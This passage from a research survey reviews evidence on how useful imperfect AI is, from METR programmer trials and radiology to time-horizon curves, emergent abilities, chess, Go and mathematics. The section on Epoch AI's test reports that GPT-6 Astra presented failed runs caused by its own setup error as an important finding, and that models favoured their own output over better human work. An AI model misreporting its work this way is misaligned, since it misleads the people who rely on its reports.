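*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of whether AI speeds up experts. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

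The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Both variables in the home-made rule were unfavourable. T was small because the programmers knew their projects so well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, which made it hard for the AI to succeed. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

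Checking explains only part of the loss. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of the programmers' time, and waiting for it took another 4%. The programmers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who knew when it saved time could have avoided the loss. They must have misjudged it or, as some of them suggested, accepted slower work because it was less tiring.

The trial supports the all-or-nothing view for experts working on code they knew intimately, but it supports the general claim much less. Becker and colleagues thought that AI might already speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also cite earlier trials in which AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster on set exercises. The 56% figure comes from building a very simple web server, an exercise that probably resembles much of the AI's training text.

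METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI made the returning programmers 18% faster, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For the new programmers, it estimates a 4% speedup, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

METR does not trust these estimates, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to record their hours. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than it estimated,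 but calls the data very weak evidence of how large. The programmers' reluctance to work without AI does not prove a gain either, since the first group had been just as sure of a benefit that did not appear in their measured times.

Self-reported figures are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed exceeds value partly because people use AI for extra work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an attractive dashboard for data that did not need one.

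These numbers are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The upward trend is more believable than the size of the gains, because the same respondents estimated both years. They reported a gradual rise, from 1.3 times in March 2025 to twice in March 2026, though the earlier figure relies on memory.

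Measuring only a programmer's own time also leaves out the time of colleagues. In many firms a second person reviews code before the firm uses it, so quicker writing can mean more reviewing for somebody else. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 programmers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. By May 2026 the individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. The data show that c and L can grow without the person using the AI noticing, but not that the firms lost overall, because the growth rates have different starting points.

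OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. By the home-made rule, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time is worth using on a three-hour task if prompting and checking take less than 83 minutes. OpenAI's researchers evidently think the agents pass that test. When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The trades were hypothetical and OpenAI sells such agents, but the answers suggest that an AI can be useful even if it fails more than half the time.

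The price of computing also belongs in c. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, which equals 16 hours of work at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its list price, but an outside firm would have to save a lot of labour to justify that bill.

### Two uses of AI in radiology

The home-made rule assumes that a person who checks an answer judges it correctly, but radiologists have not always done so. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) discusses an MIT experiment with CheXpert, a program that reads X-rays more accurately than two thirds of the radiologists in the study. Giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their average performance. They often overruled the program when it was confident, and often followed it when it was uncertain and their own reading was better.

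Autor, an economist, and Manyika, a Google executive, conclude that an imperfect attempt to replace an expert is not a first step towards a perfect one, and compare it to jumping halfway across a canyon. They add that checking every AI suggestion can use up all the time the AI saves, which is the case where c is close to T. But they think AI can help experts a great deal if its designers build it to work alongside them, so they do not hold the all-or-nothing view.

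A Swedish trial of breast screening, with about 106,000 women, tested using AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. In the comparison group two radiologists read each one, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group an AI program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the same trial showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to the medical news site ecancer.

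Under the home-made rule, checking took little extra work because the radiologist had to read the scan anyway. The design also limited the harm from mistakes, since a person still looked at every scan the program gave a low score. The program only had to be good at deciding which scans most needed a second reader. The trial shows that AI can improve skilled work without first replacing the person who does it. It compared two ways of organising the work, so it doesn't show whether the program alone reads scans better or worse than a radiologist.

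### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its own staff's jobs by giving them 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards Epoch uses for its employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

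Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.

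Hong and colleagues think such scores help explain why AI's economic effect lags behind its test results. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the October outputs if an employee had submitted it, so a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. This is the effect-jump claim for single tasks, and the home-made rule shows when it holds. An 82% draft is worth having only if a colleague can find and repair the missing 18% in less time than it would take to do the work themselves. The scores measure only the quality of the output, so we can't tell from them how long the repairs would take.

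In one of the October mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, and a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it. Epoch could not safely leave the checking to the models either, because in November they preferred their own output to better work by people.

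The test is also biased towards failure because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. Before scoring the October round, Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart, since Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates making these charts in its daily work.

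## How small gains can look sudden on long tasks, and what tests on real work show

Most intellectual work has many steps, and a mistake in an early step can spoil everything that depends on it. The break-even rule for using an imperfect AI left this out by treating the AI's work as a single attempt that succeeds or fails. When a task has many steps, a small gain in reliability at each one can turn a task the AI almost always fails into one it almost always completes. This is the best mathematical argument for the all-or-nothing view.

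Suppose a task has n steps and the AI gets each one right with probability p. If one mistake ruins the task, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of success is pⁿ. A 100-step task would then succeed 0.6% of the time when each step is 95% reliable, 37% of the time at 99%, and 90% of the time at 99.9%. Reliability per step rises by less than five percentage points over this range, but someone who saw only the finished tasks would see the system go from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

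The next table shows the same effect over time if the odds of getting one step right multiply by nine every year, the pace used earlier for the mathematician's lemmas.

| Year | One step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 88% | 29% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 87% | 25% |
| 4 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 98% | 86% |

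Adding steps to a task mostly delays the rise in its success rate. A chain ten times longer reaches the same success rate about a year later. The rise is also somewhat steeper. A single step takes two years to go from 10% to 90% success, while a long chain takes about 17 months, however many steps it has. The rise looks sudden mainly because the success rate on long tasks stays near zero for years while the individual steps improve unnoticed. A score of zero on a test of long tasks is therefore weak evidence that an AI has stopped improving, and shorter tasks would show whether it has.

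### Checking and retrying along the way

The formula pⁿ assumes that nobody looks at the work until the end. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) works out what happens when a system checks each step. Let c be the chance that the check flags a real mistake, and r the chance that the system then repairs it. Let f be the chance that the check flags a correct step, and b the chance that the needless correction breaks it. The reliability of each step becomes

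p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

If an AI gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, a check that gets four in five mistakes fixed and raises no false alarms would increase that to 99%. The chance of completing 100 steps correctly would then rise from 0.6% to 37%.

If the check also flags 5% of correct steps, and a fifth of those corrections introduce errors, the 95% system's success rate still rises from 0.6% to 14%. But the success rate of a system that was 99% reliable per step without the check falls from 37% to 30%, because it makes so few mistakes that the check introduces more errors than it fixes.

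A check that is never wrong almost removes the problem. An AI writing a proof in Lean can retry each line until the proof checker accepts it. If an attempt fails with probability ε, and a check takes v times as much work as an attempt, then n steps take on average as much work as n(1 + v)/(1 − ε) attempts, according to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026). With 100 steps, a 5% failure rate and checks that take a fifth as much work as an attempt, the total is about 126 attempts. About a quarter more work therefore raises the chance of finishing all 100 steps from 0.6% to nearly 100%. Long chains are a serious obstacle only where checking is slow or unreliable, and an imperfect tool also saves little time on those tasks.

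Voting can help where no such checker exists. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier experiments had shown language models going wrong within a few hundred. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a model and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and has only one rival, it wins with probability

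1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one mistake per million moves and a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The system made every move correctly, using fairly small models.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers knew in advance how to split it into steps, each step has one right answer, and a program can check whether two answers match. A legal brief has none of these properties. Voting also fails if the model's most common answer is wrong.

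In more realistic work, AI agents repair their mistakes less well. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software, computer use and science, and people marked the first mistake in each. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. The type of environment made a large difference. Software agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered because the programs they were working on gave detailed feedback. Agents operating a computer tended to notice that something was wrong but stay stuck.

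These results contradict both assumptions behind pⁿ. A run can survive a mistake, and mistakes are not independent, since one wrong step made the next 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong. When errors cluster, the same number of them falls on fewer runs, so more runs finish without any. If 5% of steps are wrong on average and each mistake makes the next step 12 times likelier to fail, nearly 4% of 100-step runs contain no mistake, against 0.6% when errors are independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. Runs tend to go either well or badly off course, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

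Retrying isn't always safe, because some actions, such as payments, can't be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents restarted from a saved point have repeated actions they had already taken, including payments, and that in some tests at least half of simple retries had duplicate effects.

Better checking raises success, but by amounts that vary a lot. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find the first mistake in a run, then used it to choose the best of several attempts. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a test of computer use, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software test and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis. Six leading models found the first mistake, when asked, in fewer than a third of the software and computer-use runs.

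### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

The same arithmetic was central to an argument about whether language models gain skills suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the word "emergent" for abilities that larger models had, that smaller ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, then did much better. The examples included multi-step reasoning. If such jumps were common, developers could not tell what their next model would be able to do, and the claim that capabilities jump would have strong support.

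Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Tests often gave a point only for a completely correct answer. If a model has to give a five-digit sum, gradually raising its accuracy on each digit from 50% to 80% to 95% makes its score jump from 3% to 33% to 77%. When the researchers switched to scores that gave partial credit, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

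*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives an exact formula for the link to chains. If an answer has k parts and the model gets each right with probability s, the share of fully correct answers is sᵏ. A jump in a pass-or-fail score is therefore evidence of where the pass mark lies, and only a smoother measure can show whether the model itself changed abruptly.

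*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but climbs smoothly on a finer one. The answer depends on whether one is asking about capability or usefulness. An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, so the firm that sends it cares about the exact-match score. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument weakens the claim that capability jumps, but not the claim that usefulness does.

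This explanation also doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports two multiple-choice tests on which models began to improve only after their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain level. The pattern remained when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right answer instead of the share of answers it got right.

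Work from 2025 and 2026 traced some of these jumps to chance in training. Each training run starts from random numbers, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared runs that differed only in that starting point. On some tasks, one run learned the skill and another did not, even on smooth measures of error. Small changes in model size changed the share of runs that learned it, so the odds could move smoothly while any one model either had the skill or lacked it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed small models with 14 to 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, using ten random starts at each size. Some skills appeared abruptly, at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned which earlier words it needed to draw on.

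Abrupt changes can sometimes be predicted. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports using an earlier change inside a model to predict when a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns would form. The method raised no false alarms in 18 runs in which the researchers had blocked the ability from forming. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It does not settle which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in how a model works.

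The experiments on random starts used models far smaller than today's leading systems, and each jump involved a single skill. The leap from unimpressive to superhuman that Byrnes expects would require many skills to appear together, or one new skill that the rest depend on. The dispute over emergent abilities doesn't rule that out, but separate skills that appear at random times would produce a fairly smooth average.

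### How METR fits a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, introduced the time horizon, which is meant to put long and short tasks on one scale. The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a particular kind of program, take seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a financial program run 30 times faster. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded.

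Each AI then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds on the left are zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which in the original study was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

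An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it often finishes them much faster. A firm therefore can't hand over every two-hour job. In January 2026 METR pointed out that some jobs that are hard to check, and where mistakes have serious consequences, need a success rate of 98% or more. Horizons also depend on the kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks.

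The estimates for single models are rough. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It put the later Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but found that equally reasonable ways of drawing the curve changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. The tests contain no task longer than 30 hours, and METR now regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

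Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, estimating from the data how difficulty rises with length. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A modest improvement in a model can look like a sudden jump when its horizon is in that range.

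### Single tasks can flip while the average climbs

A 50% success rate could mean that the AI has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining third. If GPT-5 had had an even chance on each task, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

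Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When an AI tried a task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The standard fitted curve predicts about 60% if each attempt is independent.

On an individual task, then, AI may go from failing every time to succeeding every time within a model or two. The success rate for the whole group of tasks still rises smoothly if this change happens at different times for different tasks, as in Smith's account of technology adoption. A worker whose job is mainly one such task could see AI become useful all at once, while an economist looking at the averages sees gradual improvement.

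The near-unanimous results also count against the simplest version of the chain model. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an AI has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, so an AI with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which is fairly close to the predicted third.

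Ord withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026), in which the rate of failure falls as a task goes on. AI would then do better than Ord had expected on tasks longer than its horizon and worse on shorter ones. The estimates are most uncertain for tasks that need high reliability. Two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

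A falling failure rate might still be an illusion, because AI finds some tasks easier than others. Even if the failure rate is constant within each task, the long tasks that AI solves will mostly be the easy ones, so the pooled data will look as if the risk of failure drops with length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a success curve of METR's kind cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however accurate the curve is. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In METR's older data, such runs of five leading models suggested either that the rate rises or that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Ord's idea remains a useful rule of thumb, but nobody has shown that AI fails on long tasks because small independent mistakes pile up.

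### MIT's test on thousands of ordinary work tasks

METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a program can mark. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech used the same kind of curve on a much wider range of work and found a different shape. They contrast two ways AI could advance. In a crashing wave, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so each improvement takes AI from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on a narrow band of tasks. In a rising tide, the curve is nearly flat, and each improvement raises success a little on short and long tasks alike.

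The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's list of job tasks. GPT-4 picked out the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, about 63% of the list. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed. In the July 2026 version of the study, 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 supplied answers to 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

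People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation judged more than 60,000 answers, without being told that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would regard it. Scores of 1 to 3 mean the answer is not useful and needs extensive or complete rework, and scores of 4 to 6 mean it is useful with edits. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use as it stands, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's.

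Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Mertens and colleagues count only scores of 7 and above as success. But 90% of answers scored at least 4, so about 30% were useful only after editing. These answers matter at least as much as the successes to the dispute between the two views, because they are worse than a person's work but still help. If AI were worthless below human level, as the strong claim holds, they would have no value. However, the scores don't show how long the editing would take, so some of these answers may fail the break-even rule.

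In MIT's results, making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27. When the researchers fitted the same curve to METR's data, the drop was 1.08, four times as large. If the success rate starts at 60%, making the task ten times longer lowers it to 53% on MIT's slope and 34% on METR's.

Newer models improved by about the same amount at every task length, which is the rising-tide pattern. Larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across task lengths from five minutes to 24 hours, the gain was 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year.

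Because task length has little effect on the success rate, cutting a job into smaller pieces does little to make the AI reliable. In 2024, the best models could already handle tasks of an hour and a half at a 60% success rate, but at 80%, the longest task they could handle never exceeded about five minutes in the period studied.

### Why the slopes differ

Mertens and colleagues consider several explanations for why MIT's curve is flatter than METR's. METR's data include tasks that take seconds, which AI almost always gets right, but dropping the shortest ones still leaves METR's slope at −0.99. Errors in the raters' estimates of task length would flatten MIT's curve, but the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 at the median to close the gap. That is unlikely, because METR found that four fifths of its own researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. Mixing strong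 and weak models could also flatten a curve, but most of the 41 models had flat curves when examined separately.

They lean towards the explanation that the tasks differ, since METR's software problems have more definite right answers. But subject matter can't be the whole reason, because computer and mathematical jobs in the MIT data had a slope of −0.29, barely steeper than the average. In legal work, where AI did worst at 49.8%, task length made no detectable difference.

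The test format is a more likely cause. Each example came with everything needed to complete it, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. Much of a real 20-hour job consists of finding documents, asking colleagues and revising the work after they reply, and the MIT format removes those steps. Mertens and colleagues show that the slope can be read as a measure of how much the chain of dependent steps grows with task length, so a test that removes most of the chain should produce a flat slope. They regard the self-contained examples as a limitation. They also note that the word limit could have hurt performance on long tasks, which would make the true curve even flatter, though most answers were well short of the limit.

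Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the flat slope in the MIT result may also mean only that human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. They stress that difficulty might still follow a single scale other than human time. AI could switch abruptly from failing to succeeding at one task after another along that scale, while a graph against human time showed a gentle rise. The MIT study can't rule this out, because each model answered a given example only once.

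The success rates probably overstate how much work firms could hand over to AI. The raters judged finished text and did not have to use it. When Epoch AI held whole pieces of work to its own staff's standards, none of the October outputs passed. The survey covers only tasks that produce text and that GPT-4 classified as ones a language model could speed up. Mertens made a similar point to Murray in *How will AI automation hit*, warning that the success rates are not the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today, partly because real firms seldom have all the information ready to hand over.

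Mertens and colleagues project that, if progress continues at the same pace, by 2030 AI will complete most of these tasks to the minimum standard 88% to 97% of the time, and better than an average worker 78% to 91% of the time. They call these figures an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and the survey is continuing, so later rounds can test the forecast. If the trend has held, the best models should now succeed on about 79% of 90-minute tasks.

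### How fast a task goes from failing to succeeding

The two slopes imply very different speeds, and a little arithmetic, which appears in neither study, shows how different. It assumes that the curves keep their shape and that the length of task AI can handle at any given success rate grows by the same factor g every year. The log-odds of success on a task of fixed length then rise each year by

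slope × log₁₀ g

where the slope is the size of the drop for a task ten times longer. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39 units of log-odds, as with the lemmas.

In the MIT data, the length of task that models can manage doubles every 2.7 months, or about 22-fold a year. For METR's newer data, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold a year. The last column uses a steeper slope than MIT's 1.08, which describes all of METR's models pooled together. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which implies a slope of about 2 for a single model.

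| | MIT tasks | METR tasks, pooled slope | METR tasks, single-model slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in log-odds for a task ten times longer | 0.27 | 1.08 | about 2 |
| Success on that task, starting from 60% | 53% | 34% | 17% |
| Yearly growth in manageable length | 22-fold | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| Yearly gain in log-odds | 0.36 | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| Time from 10% to 90% success | 12 years | 4.5 years | 2.4 years |

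On the MIT tasks, the length of task that models can complete grows fastest, but success on any given task improves by far the slowest. Mertens and colleagues warn that when the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, raising it slightly moves the point where it crosses 60% to much longer tasks. The doubling time then looks very short, although few more answers are good enough. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate at a fixed task length.

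On METR's single-model slope, AI goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at tasks of a given length in about two and a half years, close to the two-year limit this report set for a capability jump. If the length of tasks AI can complete grows eightfold a year, tasks ten times longer follow about 13 months later, so a programmer who does both hour-long and ten-hour jobs would see AI succeed at the shorter ones first. On MIT's figures, the gap is about nine months but the rise takes 12 years, so success on short and long tasks increases almost together.

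## How AI went from weak to superhuman in chess, Go and mathematics

Chess, Go and mathematics are test cases for the claim that AI is useless until it reaches human level, because AI has matched the best people in all three, though in mathematics only at proving theorems. The three dates that matter in each field are when experts first got real use out of AI, when AI matched the best people, and when a person working with AI stopped doing better than AI alone. If the claim is right, the first two dates should be close together.

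| Field | First real use by experts | Level with the best people | Human help stops adding anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1980s | 1997 | Unclear, probably between 2005 and the late 2010s |
| Go | About 2016 | 2016 | 2017, with rare exceptions |
| Mathematics | 2023 to 2025 | Summer and autumn of 2026 | Not yet on the hardest problems |

### Chess

Chess players learned from computers long before computers could beat the best of them. In the 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs calculated perfect play for endings with a few pieces left. His results showed that two bishops can beat a lone knight in an ending that experts had generally considered a draw. By the early 1990s grandmasters were using commercial programs such as Fritz to look for mistakes in their preparation, though these programs were still weaker than top players in long games. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's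 Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

The weaker programs helped because a grandmaster could check their advice quickly. If a program found that a move lost a knight five moves later, the player could confirm it by playing through the sequence. Players could use the program's tactical warnings and ignore its poor judgement of long-term plans.

Kasparov then promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer. In 1998 he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov under these rules, a month after beating him 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he explained that the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with chess programs, called engines, but two American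 amateurs using three ordinary computers won. They were good at deciding which engine to trust in which kind of position.

It is hard to say when that skill stopped mattering. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle event, people with engines won 53 games and engines alone won 42, but these counts can't be compared without knowing how many games each side played. Correspondence chess gives better evidence, because its players may use engines and have days to think about each move. Recent correspondence world championship finals have consisted almost entirely of draws. Either people no longer improve on the engines' moves, or modern engines play so well that there is almost nothing left to improve.

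Chess therefore had a middle period of at least 20 years in which neither people nor machines made the other redundant, which is strong evidence against the uselessness claim.

### Go

Go is the best case for the view that AI becomes useful all at once. In 1998 Martin Müller, a computer scientist and strong amateur, gave one of the best programs a head start of 29 stones and still won. By 2013 the program Crazy Stone needed only four stones to beat Yoshio Ishida, a former champion. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 without a head start in March 2016. An improved version won 60 online games against leading professionals around the start of 2017. That May it beat a team of five professionals who were allowed to consult each other.

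Professional Go players made little use of programs for serious study before AlphaGo, then quickly came to depend on them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong program to judge millions of moves professionals had played since 1950. Move quality barely changed for more than 60 years, then rose after AlphaGo.

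The middle period in Go was short partly because progress was fast. Go programs took three years to go from a four-stone head start to beating Lee, while chess programs took 14 years to go from master strength, in 1983, to beating Kasparov. A Go program's advice was probably also harder to check. Playing out five moves can't test a weak program's assessment of who controls the centre of the board, so professionals had little reason to listen until the program's assessments were more accurate than their own.

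Even superhuman Go programs have weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a leading program, without a computer's help during play. He slowly encircled the program's stones, a strategy that another AI had found by searching for ways to beat KataGo. A person watching for that pattern could still have helped the program.

### People combined with AI in other work

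*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, though they did better than people working alone. The combination did better than the person alone when the person was stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Compared with the better of the two, it also tended to do worse on decision tasks, such as spotting fake reviews, and better on tasks that involved creating something.

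This matches what happened in chess and Go, where people improved the results while they still had knowledge that the machine lacked, and later made the results worse. The decision tasks resemble the radiology experiment in which doctors overruled a program that was right. But the experiments predate today's models, and most of them gave people a fixed way of using the AI, whereas the winners of the 2005 freestyle tournament succeeded by working out a better one.

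### Mathematicians' uses of AI up to early 2026

Mathematicians first used language models mainly to search the literature. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that in earlier years the models were best at finding forgotten proofs in obscure references. A model that often gets sums wrong can still find a paper whose title the mathematician doesn't know, which the mathematician can then read.

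The next advance came in July 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, finishing one point short of a gold medal. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, attributes the missing point to the mix of questions. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but that year's exam had two combinatorics problems, the kind the systems found hardest.

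In 2025 the models became useful in research. Terence Tao and three colleagues tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which writes programs and gradually improves them, on 67 problems. It beat the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team took a day or two per result, often working outside its own fields.

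Ernest Ryu's work in October 2025 shows how an unreliable model can save a mathematician a great deal of time. Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to prove that an optimization method devised by Yurii Nesterov in 1983 always settles on an answer. Nearly all the proofs ChatGPT gave him were wrong, but the steps before each mistake were often correct and interesting. He checked them, kept the good ones and put them into the next prompt. After about 12 hours of work over three days he had proved a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result.

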